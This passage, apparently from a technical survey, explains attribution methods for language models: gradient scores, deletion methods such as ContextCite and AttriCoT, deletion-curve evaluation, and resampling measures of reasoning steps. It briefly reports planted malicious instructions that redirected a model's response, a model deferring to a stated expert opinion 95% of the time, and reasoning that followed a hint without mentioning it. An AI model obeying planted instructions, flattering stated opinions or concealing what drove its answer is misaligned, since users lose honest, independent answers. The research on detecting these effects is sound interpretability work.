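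AttnLRP's concentration on nearby tokens can reflect causal influence, so it is not evidence of fluency. AttnLRP mostly measures influence with the reasoning held fixed, and under that condition the line "5 × 4 = 20" is the main cause of the answer in the notebook solution. To find out which part of the question determined the answer, one would have to let the reasoning change too. Pan and colleagues themselves call the concentration on nearby tokens "structurally expected".

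They also ranked the input tokens alone, excluding the model's own output, and measured what percentage of the tokens known to matter appeared in the top 10%. It was 26% without reasoning and below 10% with long reasoning. A random ranking would average 10%, so the method was useless for this purpose when the reasoning was long. The reasoning's large share of the score can't fully explain this, because shrinking every input token's score by the same factor would leave the ranking unchanged. The scores must also have shifted among the input tokens, away from the ones known to matter.

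The remedy is to trace in stages. FlashTrace, their method, first attributes the answer to everything before it, then uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights and attributes those tokens in turn. Its basic measure is how much a vector $y$ inside the network would shrink without one token's contribution $z$:

$$\max(0,\ \lVert y \rVert_1 - \lVert y - z \rVert_1)$$

This measure contains no output probability, so the factor $(1-p_y)$ doesn't appear. Pan and colleagues describe it as a measure of how much information passes from one token to another. That isn't a causal effect, and they use separate perturbation tests to check whether it predicts causal importance. They report that a single extra stage improves the results. FlashTrace also handles the whole answer at once, whereas integrated gradients can take over ten hours to explain an output of 5,000 tokens.

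*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* states the finding more generally in its lay summary, which says that existing tools tend to credit the model's intermediate thoughts over the original input. The experiment that isolates the effect used one attribution method and one model, but conversations with AI agents provide similar evidence. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an agent's messages back to the earlier turns they came from. On the TauBench conversations, two methods found 18% of the true sources when applied once and 87% when applied in stages, averaged over several models.

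*Tokengeist* also reports that a search method that matches texts by meaning, and has no access to the model's internals or probabilities, improved from 40% to 77% on the same conversations when applied in stages. The model's probabilities therefore can't explain why this method failed to find distant sources in one step. The simpler explanation is that an answer resembles the message just before it more than it resembles the original source.

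### Large gradients on "because" and "therefore"

Probability is a more plausible explanation for a result in *GradCuit* (Yu, Shen and colleagues, 2026). GradCuit tries to improve a model's answers without changing its weights. It adds the phrase "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the prompt and adjusts the vectors that represent this phrase halfway through the network. The same model checks the final answer. If it rejects the answer, GradCuit changes the vectors to make the whole rejected solution less probable, and the model tries again, up to ten times.

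Yu and colleagues measured the length of each generated token's gradient with respect to the adjusted vectors to see what the vectors affect. They used LLaMA-3.2-3B on three sets of math and science questions, and sorted the tokens into formatting, reasoning connectors, explanation, answer markers and answer content. Connectors such as "because", "therefore" and "then" had the longest gradients on all three sets. Yu and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly influence how the model connects and advances its reasoning.

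The paper doesn't control for token probability, so surprisal is an untested alternative explanation. It reports neither the probability nor the entropy of the tokens in each category, and it doesn't repeat the measurement with an output quantity that removes the factor $(1-p_y)$. A connector such as "therefore" could be replaced by "so", "thus" or "hence", while a number in the final answer is often a copy of one a few words earlier. If the connector has a probability of 0.4 and the number 0.98, the factor for log-probabilities, which GradCuit optimizes, is 0.6 for the connector and 0.02 for the number. The connector's gradient would then be 30 times as long even if the vectors affected both contrasts equally. If Yu and colleagues differentiated the probability itself, the ratio would still be about 12.

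The model always wrote its most probable next token in these experiments, which rules out very surprising choices, but a token with a probability of 0.4 can easily be the most probable one. The conclusion may also be right, because a small change could redirect the reasoning at a position where several words are possible. For example, "however" leads somewhere different from "therefore". Comparing connectors with other tokens of equal probability, or using the gradient of the log-odds, could separate these explanations.

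Even if connectors ranked higher in that comparison, this would show only that the adjusted vectors affect the connectors. Whether the connectors affect the answer would still be untested. Replacing "so" with "therefore" in the notebook solution would almost certainly leave the answer at 20.

GradCuit's accuracy doesn't show whether its gradients measure influence either. With answers in one standard format, average accuracy across five models rose from 60.5% with ordinary step-by-step prompting to 66.6%. Adding the phrase without adjusting its vectors gave 62.0%, and adjusting them in random directions gave about 64.2%, so more than half of the gain didn't require gradients. The rest of the gain shows that gradients help improve answers, but not that they explain them.

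### Attribution to internal components

Attribution methods can also score parts of the network, such as attention heads and MLP blocks (the layers between the attention steps that process each token's vector separately). Researchers can check gradient-based scores for these components against a direct measurement of causal effect. They run the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". They then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first and measure how much the logit of "Paris" falls relative to that of "Rome".

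Attribution patching estimates the same effect for all components at once. It multiplies the difference between the two activations by the gradient in the first run:

$$s_H = \big(h(\text{France}) - h(\text{Italy})\big) \cdot \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}$$

Here $h$ is the activation of component $H$, and $\ell$ is the difference between the two logits. The formula assumes that the output changes linearly as one activation turns into the other, so saturation can bring the estimate near zero even when swapping the whole activation would change the answer.

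*Matryoshka attribution* compares this kind of estimate with direct interventions and several other methods on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers 12 combinations of model and task. The stronger methods included direct interventions and expected gradients, which averages the gradient over points between the two inputs. The weaker gradient methods largely agreed with the stronger ones about attention heads but disagreed with them about MLP blocks.

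Since the gradient methods explained a difference of two logits, the factor $(1-p_y)$ can't have caused the disagreement. Curvature is a more likely reason, because replacing an entire MLP block's output is a large change, which the slope at one point may predict poorly. The success of expected gradients fits this explanation. The gradient methods therefore failed to find the cause, but there is no sign that their scores depended on probability.

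The paper's own method learns the scores by choosing a random number $k$ at each training step, keeping the activations of roughly the $k$ highest-scoring components, and replacing the others with activations from the second prompt. It then adjusts the scores to keep the output close to the original. The benchmark tests a ranking in nearly the same way, by measuring how much of the logit difference survives when only the top components keep their activations. The learned scores reached 5.6 on the benchmark's hidden test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up, but part of that lead probably comes from training on almost the same task as the test. On a different measure, which favors small sets of components that preserve the answer, integrated gradients sometimes did slightly better than the standard version.

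Direct interventions on single components are an imperfect standard too. If two attention heads do the same job, replacing either one alone may change nothing, so both appear unimportant. *Matryoshka attribution* notes that a complete account would have to test every combination of components, which takes $2^n$ runs for $n$ components.

### Attribution to training examples

The dependence on probability is clearest in attribution to training data, where TracIn's dot product favors training examples with long gradients. The gradient of the loss on one token with respect to the logits has a length between $(1-p_y)$ and about $1.4(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the token's probability. This length is at most 0.014 for a token with probability 0.99 and at least 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Garbled web pages or lists of rare names, which contain many low-probability tokens, can therefore score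 highly for many unrelated questions.

Suppose we want to know why a model says that Paris is the capital of France, and the test gradient has length 1. One training passage states the fact, and its gradient has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8 with the test gradient. Another passage is garbled, and its gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1. TracIn ranks passages by dot product, which is 0.8 for the first and 1.0 for the second, so it ranks the garbled passage first. Cosine similarity, which LESS uses, doesn't depend on gradient length, so it ranks the relevant passage first.

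It isn't obvious that normalizing gives the more accurate answer, though. In the simplest kind of training, one step on an example moves the weights by the learning rate $\eta$ times that example's gradient $g_{\text{train}}$, and the test loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{test}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{test}} \cdot g_{\text{train}}.$$

A surprising passage changes the model more, and the dot product correctly counts this as influence. Normalizing removes this effect, so the ranking depends more on whether the passage pushes the model in the relevant direction. That may be what most users want, but it is somewhat different from measuring influence. The comparison is more complicated in real training, because common optimizers rescale the gradients before applying them.

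The same ambiguity appears in fact tracing, the task of finding the training examples that express a given fact. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) found that both gradient methods and methods based on the model's internal representations did worse at this task than BM25. BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and doesn't use the language model. One obstacle they identified was gradient saturation on facts the model already knows well.

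BM25 beat gradient methods at finding passages that state a fact, but this doesn't show that gradient methods were poor at measuring influence, because a passage can state a fact without having taught it to the model. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) measured the two separately in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They used an improved gradient method to search over 160 billion tokens of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. BM25 was still better at finding passages that contained the fact, but the gradient method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to state the fact when it was trained on them for one more step.

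That second test somewhat favors gradient methods, since a gradient approximates the effect of a small training step. But the split result means that word overlap can't be the standard for influence. A passage might help a model answer "Paris" by making Paris a more common answer to questions about cities. Chang and colleagues found that the two standards agreed more closely as models grew larger and trained on more text.

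## Does deleting text measure its influence or the damage of broken text?

Perturbation methods change the text instead of differentiating. To score a sentence $i$, a program keeps the model's output $y$ exactly as the model wrote it, deletes the sentence from the preceding text $x$, runs the model again and compares the two log-probabilities:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

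In the notebook problem, suppose the model assigns the output "20" a probability of 0.90, and deleting "5 × 4 = 20" lowers this to 0.45. The deleted sentence's score is then log 2, or 0.69. Computing this score doesn't require generating new text, because one pass through the network gives the probability of every token in a fixed output.

Deleting text is a real intervention, so a high score does mean that the deletion changed the model's prediction. But a deletion can also change the prediction in ways other than removing information.

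### Three ways to use deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes many sentences at once. It keeps or drops each sentence of a document with equal probability, records the probability of the fixed response, and repeats this with new random selections. It then fits a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the response from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the model is its score. The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, and this keeps the number of runs low. In one example, 32 random selections were enough for a document of 98 sentences.

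With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients and text similarity on three summarization and question-answering datasets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested it where the cause was known. They planted malicious instructions in documents, and when these changed the model's response, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

AttriCoT applies deletion to a model's reasoning. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the question and the response into units, such as sentences, and explain each response unit $y_t$ by the units before it. They use a linear structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes:

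$$\frac{1}{|y_t|}\log p(y_t \mid \text{earlier units}) \approx \gamma_t + \sum_i w_{i,t}\,[\text{unit } i \text{ is present}]$$

The bracket equals 1 or 0, and the weight $w_{i,t}$ is the score. One pass with a unit deleted gives the log-probabilities of all later units, so a question of $S$ units and a response of $T$ units require only $S + T$ passes. The causal model adds little to the default version, which deletes one unit at a time, because without an optional LASSO penalty the best-fitting weights are the differences $s_i$, averaged per token. Deleting random pairs as well doubles the computation and improved the results by about 1% at most.

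Wei and colleagues tested the scores by deleting the highest-scoring units and measuring how far the log-probability fell. On grade-school math problems, AttriCoT beat the better version of Thought Anchors, a masking method and its closest rival, by 3% to 19% depending on the model. Across five datasets and four models, Thought Anchors did better only once, by a small margin.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) replaces all the prompt tokens to be explained with the end-of-text marker and measures how much the log-probability of the whole response falls. A backward pass then distributes this drop among the tokens. It uses the slope of the straight line between the masked run and the real one, whereas ordinary backpropagation uses the slope at the real input. For the earlier function that rises to 1 and then stays flat, this gives a score of 1, the same as integrated gradients.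 The scores add up to the measured drop, and tokens that made the response less likely get negative scores. The division is partly a convention, because when two quantities that the network multiplies both change, the method splits their joint effect equally.

On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace scored best among seven methods on a deletion test in 10 of 13 tasks. It was also better than FlashTrace at finding facts hidden in long texts. Across six such tasks, the 10% of tokens it ranked highest contained 14% to 78% of the relevant text, compared with 8% to 53% for FlashTrace.

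### Text unlike anything in training

Deleting words can leave a kind of text the model never saw in training. The prediction may then change only because the input is strange, as can happen with scrambled images. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, reply to this well-known objection that, for a single trained model, replacing the words unambiguously caused the prediction to change.

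Their own objection is that the score then depends on things nobody expects. Suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative, and someone explains its predictions by replacing the word with a mask token. The classifier never learned what to predict for a lone mask token, so its output there depends largely on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights. That output enters the score of every word, although people expect the scores to reflect what the model learned from data.

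Hase and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on ordinary examples together with copies that had most of their words removed. Accuracy on normal text fell by only 0.7 points on average, but the deletion scores changed a lot. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, deleting the words that a random search found most important lowered the standard model's confidence by 55.8 points. For the model trained with the shortened copies, the drop was 31.6 points. The difference, about 43% of the original drop, may reflect the standard model's unfamiliarity with missing words, although the retrained model may also have learned to rely on different words.

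Deleting one whole sentence from a long document should do less damage than removing pieces from a short passage, but it can still change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the middle sentence changes the meaning of "He" from Charlie to John. Words depend on one another even more than sentences do, which may be one reason ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less accurately when it scored words instead of sentences.

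The damage from deletion could also raise the scores of high-probability words. Deleting "by" from "step by step" breaks a fixed phrase, while deleting "awkward" from "a short, awkward sentence" does much less harm. Words that grammar or idiom requires, like "by" here, are usually easy to predict. This conjecture could be tested by comparing deletion scores for predictable and surprising words that carry the same amount of information.

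### Information that survives the deletion

If a document states a fact twice, deleting one copy changes nothing. Suppose the log-odds of the right answer are 3 (a probability of 0.95) when at least one copy is present, and −3 (0.05) when neither is. The table shows each copy's score when we delete one sentence at a time, and when we fit an unpenalized linear model to random deletions of half the text.

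| Copies of the fact | Deleting one at a time | Random deletions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 |

Random deletions help because they sometimes remove all the other copies, but this becomes rare as the number of copies grows. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that their linear model may fail when information is repeated, and they suggest checking its predictions on a few deletions that weren't used to fit it.

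Reasoning repeats itself because each step restates the results it uses. In the notebook solution, the line after "so paid: 5" begins with 5, so deleting only the decisive sentence still leaves the model the number it needs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same problem for a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age comes from a birth date in the document, but an attribution method may give the document no credit for it, because the model can compute the age from its own previous sentence.

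### An output the model would no longer write

All three methods score a fixed output, even when the model would write something else given the altered text. Suppose the model wrote "The total comes to 20", but after a deletion it would write "It costs 20 dollars". The log-probability of the original wording falls sharply, although the answer is the same.

Deleting text can also understate its influence. A deletion may change the course of the reasoning, but the program scores each later token as a continuation of the original response, so the change shows up in only a few places. For example, after "5 × 4 =", the next token is almost certainly "20", whatever the question was.

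Long responses make both errors worse. Suppose deleting a stock phrase lowers the log-probability of each of 400 response tokens by 0.01, while deleting the price of a notebook lowers the probability of a single token, "4", from 0.95 to 0.05. The stock phrase gets a score of 4.0 and the price gets 2.9. DeltaTrace can have this problem when it explains a full response, because it adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens.

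Wei and colleagues acknowledge the restriction by calling their subject "local causality", meaning the dependencies within one specific piece of reasoning. The alternative is to let the model write new continuations after each change, which they say takes significantly more computation.

### Ratios of small probabilities

A difference in log-probability is the logarithm of a ratio, so a rise in probability from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as much as one from 0.1 to 1, even though the first hardly affects what the model writes. The table compares two changes on three scales.

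| Without the sentence | With it | Rise in probability | Rise in log-probability | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

The first change is more than three times as large as the second in log-probability, but smaller on the other two scales. To count how many sentences matter to a response, Cohen-Wang and colleagues called a sentence relevant if removing it changed the response's probability by a factor of at least 2. By that rule, a sentence that raises the probability from 0.001 to 0.002 is relevant, but one that raises it from 0.50 to 0.95 isn't.

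Ratios are hard to avoid for long outputs. A response of 40 tokens with a mean log-probability of −0.5 has a total probability of about two in a billion, and no deletion can change that noticeably in absolute terms. ContextCite's log-odds don't avoid ratios either, because for probabilities this small they are practically equal to the log-probability. The sensible choice is to explain only the short part of the output that contains the answer.

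### Why the last step gets the highest score

*What Really Counts?* (Ferrao, Basar and colleagues, 2025), a student project at the University of Groningen, applied ContextCite to reasoning in five languages. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, worked through 250 grade-school math problems in each language. The study treated the model's reasoning steps as the document and its final number as the response.

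In all five languages, the last step before the answer most often received the highest score. Ferrao and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the scores from the first step to the last, and the slopes below give its rise.

| Language | Accuracy | Slope, correct answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 48.8% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
| German | 37.6% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
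| Chinese | 35.2% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

The paper concludes that the scores overemphasize the final step, particularly when the answer is wrong. The evidence that wrong answers make this worse is weak, because the slope is steeper for them in only three languages. One of these is Bengali, where the model averaged 1.04 steps per solution and got about nine problems right.

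The concentration on the last step looks real, and copying probably explains much of it. The last step usually contains the final calculation, so the model only has to repeat the number. Copying is a form of causal influence when the other steps stay fixed, but the score doesn't show which step arrived at 5 paid notebooks. Later steps also restate earlier results, while no step restates the result of the last one, so deletion would give the last step a higher score even if every step had been necessary.

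The model might also favor recent text regardless of its content. Inserting an irrelevant sentence between the last step and the answer would test this. If that sentence received the highest score, the cause would be position, and if the calculation still did, the cause would be copying. Ferrao and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to the question instead, so their results don't distinguish position from copying. They also computed gradients for eight problems each in English, French and German, and again found the last step most important. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of ContextCite, but gradients also hold the earlier steps fixed and would respond to copying in the same way.

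The pattern was weaker in a second model, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained on the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. In Chinese, its last step received the highest score 42% of the time, compared with 81% for the first model. Ferrao and colleagues read this as a sign of "less myopic and more holistic" reasoning, but its accuracy in Chinese was slightly lower than the first model's, at 31.2%. Models of this type often check their work, and if this one stated its result more than once, repetition alone would spread the scores out.

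AttriCoT's scores follow a different pattern when they measure a step's influence on later steps instead of on the answer. Wei and colleagues found that a step's average influence on later steps, weighted toward the nearest ones, was roughly constant through the middle of the reasoning. On grade-school math, it fell toward the end for all four models. So the last step seems to dominate because the scores are explaining the final answer, and its dominance doesn't mean that earlier steps did nothing.

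### Replacing text instead of deleting it

The obvious way to avoid broken text is to fill the gap with something plausible. *ICE* (2026) replaces tokens with ones from other examples, which keeps the text the same length. It first filters out words that would hint at a particular answer, but reports that the filter doesn't catch everything. It also recommends comparing several kinds of replacement, since each has its own artifacts.

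A more thorough version draws many replacements from a language model and averages the predictions. It did surprisingly badly when Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing random words from a classifier's input. Accuracy was often more than 10 points lower than with the best method, which was either replacing the words with a mask token or stopping the network from attending to them. Hase and colleagues treat lost accuracy as a sign that the input is unnatural, but that is questionable for this method. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "wonderful" where the review had "terrible", the text is natural and the classifier should change its answer.

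Experiments on images also suggest that no filler is neutral. In *Back to the Baseline* (2025), the fillers that removed information most effectively also pushed images away from the training data fastest, and using a model to fill in the removed region didn't solve the problem. Mask tokens aren't a general solution for text either. *ICE* reports that they lead generative models to produce degenerate outputs.

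*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) goes further and calls an attribution valid only if the model's training included the kind of change used to compute it. Retraining can meet this condition, but the scores then explain the retrained model, not the original.

Better fillers fix only the unnatural text. Replacing "so paid: 5" with something plausible still leaves the 5 in the next line, and the output is still fixed. Resampling deals with both remaining problems by having the model rewrite everything after the change.

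### Deletion curves share the assumption

Researchers usually judge attribution scores with a deletion curve. They remove tokens in order from highest score to lowest and record the output's probability at each stage. A method does well if the probability falls early, because this suggests that the output depended on the highest-scoring tokens.

Methods score well on this test if they predict the effect of deletions, whatever causes that effect. If removing "by" lowers the probability of "20" only because the phrase now reads oddly, a deletion method will still give "by" a score, and the deletion curve will support that score. Replacing "by" with a harmless alternative would reveal the mistake, but this test only deletes text.

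Attribution methods and the tests used to evaluate them often overlap almost completely. AttriCoT deletes units and measures log-probability, and so does the test that ranks it first. DeltaTrace and its deletion test use the same end-of-text marker. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) define influence as the effect of removing text, train AT2 to predict that effect, and evaluate it by removing text. They point out that deleting each sentence in turn gives the best possible result on their test when the test removes a single sentence. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar point about a method that sets features to zero. That paper counts how often the predicted class changes instead of measuring the change in probability.

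Unfamiliar inputs also make such tests easier to score well on. On SNLI, a set of sentence pairs, Hase and colleagues searched for small sets of words that would keep the classifier confident after they removed the rest. With only those words, the standard model was 1.5 points more confident than on the full text, while the model trained on text with gaps was 15.4 points less confident. They explain that words that push confidence to an extreme are easier to find when the model has never learned to handle such inputs.

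Processing the curve can hide signs that deletion damaged the text. Suppose the normalized probability runs 1, 0.4, 0.7, 0 as more text disappears. The rebound to 0.7 suggests that the first deletion broke something or that the second removed evidence against the output. Liang and colleagues replace each value with the lowest so far, which gives 1, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and erases the rebound. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which attributes the reasoning of models that read both images and text, does the same.

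Deleting only a little of the input limits the damage. AttriCoT's curves end after 20% of the units, and *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025) uses small deletions because large masks and unnatural fillers can dominate the result. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two methods that change the test itself: ROAR retrains the model after each removal, and ROAD fills in the gaps. It adds that the ROAD work showed that even the shape of a deleted region can reveal the correct class.

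A test that doesn't depend on deletion can rank attribution methods differently. In three of DeltaTrace's tasks, Qwen3-8B had to retrieve two, four or eight hidden facts at once. In all three, DeltaTrace found more of the relevant text than FlashTrace but did worse on the deletion curve. With eight facts, DeltaTrace found 13.6% of the relevant text and FlashTrace found 7.7%, but their deletion curves scored 0.43 and 0.35, where lower is better. FlashTrace traced back through more stages in the relevant-text test than in the deletion test, which may explain some of the disagreement.

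## How is the causal influence of a reasoning step measured?

Researchers can cut a solution off after a given sentence, have the model write the rest many times, and count the final answers, instead of scoring a fixed output. Each complete continuation is called a rollout. If 45 of 50 rollouts end in 20, the estimated chance of answering 20 from that point is 0.90. Repeating this after every sentence shows where in the reasoning the chance rises or falls.

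These counts don't depend on how probable any particular wording of the answer is, which makes them a good standard for judging scores that take less compute. But there are several ways to compare the counts, and they can give different results for the same sentence.

### Forced answers and resampled reasoning

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) defines three measures of a sentence's importance, each a KL divergence between two distributions of final answers.

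Forced-answer importance is measured by interrupting the model's reasoning and adding "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to answer at once. This is done 100 times just before a sentence and 100 times just after it, and the two sets of answers are compared.

Resampling importance lets the model finish its reasoning. It compares 100 rollouts that start just before sentence $S$, where the model writes some new sentence $T$ in its place, with 100 that start just after $S$:

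$$\text{importance}_r(S) = D_{KL}\big[\,p(A')\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A'$ is the final answer when the model rewrites the sentence, and $A$ is the answer when it keeps $S$.

Counterfactual importance is the same comparison restricted to the rewritten rollouts in which $T$ differs in meaning from $S$. $T$ counts as different if the cosine similarity between the two sentences' embeddings is below 0.8, the median in the data.

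Bogdan and colleagues applied these measures to R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They chose ten math problems that it solves 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Forced-answer importance was highest for sentences that carry out calculations, while counterfactual importance was highest for sentences that make a plan, express doubt or backtrack. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed a similar pattern for counterfactual importance.

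The rankings differ on a problem about how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model's reasoning first leads toward 20, because each of the five digits takes up to four bits, but the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The share of rollouts that reach the right answer, 19, rises sharply at the 13th sentence, where the model introduces a plan to convert the number to decimal. Forced answering doesn't identify this sentence as important, presumably because the model hasn't calculated anything yet.

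Resampling importance and counterfactual importance differ most for sentences that the model would have written anyway. Calculations are often like this, since a rewritten calculation usually has the same content as the original. The formula implies that resampling importance underestimates the importance of such sentences, although Bogdan and colleagues suggest that it may overestimate it. If most of the rewritten sentences mean the same as $S$, most of the rollouts behind $A'$ effectively contain $S$, which makes the two distributions more similar and lowers the score. The filter corrects this, but it may leave very few rollouts to compare, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten.

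They also tried a method that needs less compute. It blocks all later attention to one sentence and measures how much the predictions for each later sentence change. Its scores for pairs of sentences had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the scores from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking attention keeps the later text fixed and therefore measures only direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

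### Step advantage

A KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether a step moved the model toward an answer or away from it. It also counts changes among answers other than the one being studied. Suppose the chance of answering 20 stays at 0.5, while a step changes the chance of 24 from 0.4 to 0.1 and the chance of 28 from 0.1 to 0.4, both wrong answers. The divergence is 0.42. A step that raises the chance of 20 from 0.5 to 0.9, with only one other answer possible, has a divergence of 0.51.

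Step advantage avoids both problems by following a single answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, take it from reinforcement learning. Let $V(s)$ be the chance of reaching the chosen answer from the text $s$. The advantage of adding step $a$ is then

$$A(s, a) = V(s \text{ followed by } a) - V(s).$$

The chosen answer can be the correct one or the model's original answer, right or wrong. Du and colleagues mostly use the second version, which they call self-advantage, because it shows what led the model to that answer.

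Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six math benchmarks, from grade-school questions (GSM8K) to the AIME competitions. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, each wrote ten responses to every problem with "thinking" mode off, for 1,800 responses per model. The smallest model also answered three of the benchmarks with thinking on. They treated each paragraph of a response as a step and ran 50 rollouts from every step.

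### Telling a real change from sampling noise

Fifty rollouts are too few to judge a single step. When the true chance is 0.5, the difference between two estimates from 50 rollouts each has a standard error of 0.10. Reliably detecting a real change of 0.1 would take about 392 rollouts at each point. Math-Shepherd, an earlier method for labeling steps to train process reward models, used only eight, which gives a standard error of 0.25.

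Du and colleagues address this by pooling rollouts from neighboring steps. If the chance of the answer stays level for 25 steps, those steps together provide 1,250 rollouts. An algorithm divides each response into stretches where the chance is level, and the boundaries between them are called changepoints. They tuned the algorithm on simulated responses in which the chance never changed, so that it found a false changepoint in at most 2% of them.

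A step counts as consequential only if the change has at least a 95% probability of exceeding 0.1 in either direction and the data locate the change at that one step. Of 17,310 changepoints across all the models, 7,563 met both conditions.

The resulting labels seem reliable. When Du and colleagues split the rollouts in half, 97% to 99% of the steps selected with one half also passed with the other. With ordinary significance tests on each step separately, only 10% to 36% did.

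The method misses some smaller effects. In simulations, it found a jump of 0.3 about 96% of the time but a jump of 0.15 only about half the time, so its count of consequential steps is conservative. It can also attribute a gradual change to a single step. When the simulated chance rose evenly over five steps, the method labeled a step as consequential 81% of the time. Du and colleagues found signs of such gradual rises in 4% to 13% of responses, most often with thinking on.

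The main obstacle to wider use is the amount of computation required. The solutions in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens, so 100 rollouts per sentence requires 14,400 rollouts for a solution of average length. If rollouts average half the length of the full solution, that is about 30 million generated tokens. A gradient score for the same solution takes one backward pass per output quantity.

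Measuring the influence of a kind of sentence takes less compute than measuring that of an individual sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) did this for Qwen3-8B's decisions on whether to interview a job candidate. They ran only one rollout from each sentence in 500 responses per version of a résumé, then averaged the results over sentences with similar meanings. Sentences like "But the question is whether to interview" tended to make a yes more likely. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a no 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

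### Few steps change the answer by themselves

About 1.8% of the smallest model's steps were consequential with thinking off, compared with about 0.5% with thinking on. Nearly every response to the AIME problems from the models with thinking off had at least one consequential step, but many responses to the easier grade-school problems had none.

Two self-checks from one response to a geometry problem show how much similar-looking steps can differ in their effect on the answer. In the first, the model considers whether "I made an error in the problem setup", and the chance that it gives its eventual answer doesn't change. Later it considers whether "my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and that chance rises from about 52% to 94%. The position of point A did contain a sign error. Du and colleagues call the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. This slightly overstates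 the similarity, since the second step names a specific possible error, but a reader would have to check the coordinates to know that the model was right.

Among correct responses with thinking off, expressions of doubt and self-checks were the most likely to be consequential. *Thought Anchors* also found that doubt matters, but it found self-checks less important. In incorrect responses, the step that states the final answer was consequential most often. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often makes up a wrong answer at the end instead of building toward it.

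If a response has no consequential steps, the prompt may have settled the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, with thinking on, 100 online posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of responses contained a consequential step. When the prompt added that an expert thought the post's author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model agreed with the expert 95% of the time.

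It can also mean that the influence is spread over many steps. Ten steps that each raise the chance of an answer by 0.05 raise it by 0.5 in total, yet none passes the threshold of 0.1. Macar and colleagues found something similar with multiple-choice questions that came with a hint toward a wrong answer. They selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, and copied more and more of this reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible.

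### A necessary step can have zero advantage

In the notebook problem, the chance of answering 20 was already 0.90 before the decisive sentence and stayed there after it, so that sentence has a step advantage of zero. Yet changing its 5 to a 6 lowered the chance to 0.05. Both results are correct because the answer depends on the 5, but the model was going to write the 5 anyway, so writing it didn't raise the chance of answering 20.

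Du and colleagues derive the exact relation between the two measures. Let $\pi$ be the probability that the model writes step $a$ at this point, and let $A_{\text{LOO}}$ be the leave-one-out advantage, which compares $a$ with the average of everything else the model might have written. Since $V(s)$ is an average over all possible next steps, including $a$ itself,

$$A(s,a) = (1-\pi)\,A_{\text{LOO}}(s,a).$$

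The table applies this to the notebook problem, with an assumed 0.90 chance of answering 20 if the model works out, in any wording, that 5 notebooks are paid for, and an assumed 0.05 chance if it gets another number.

| Probability of working out 5 | Chance of 20 before the step | Step advantage | Leave-one-out advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.85 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.85 |
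| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

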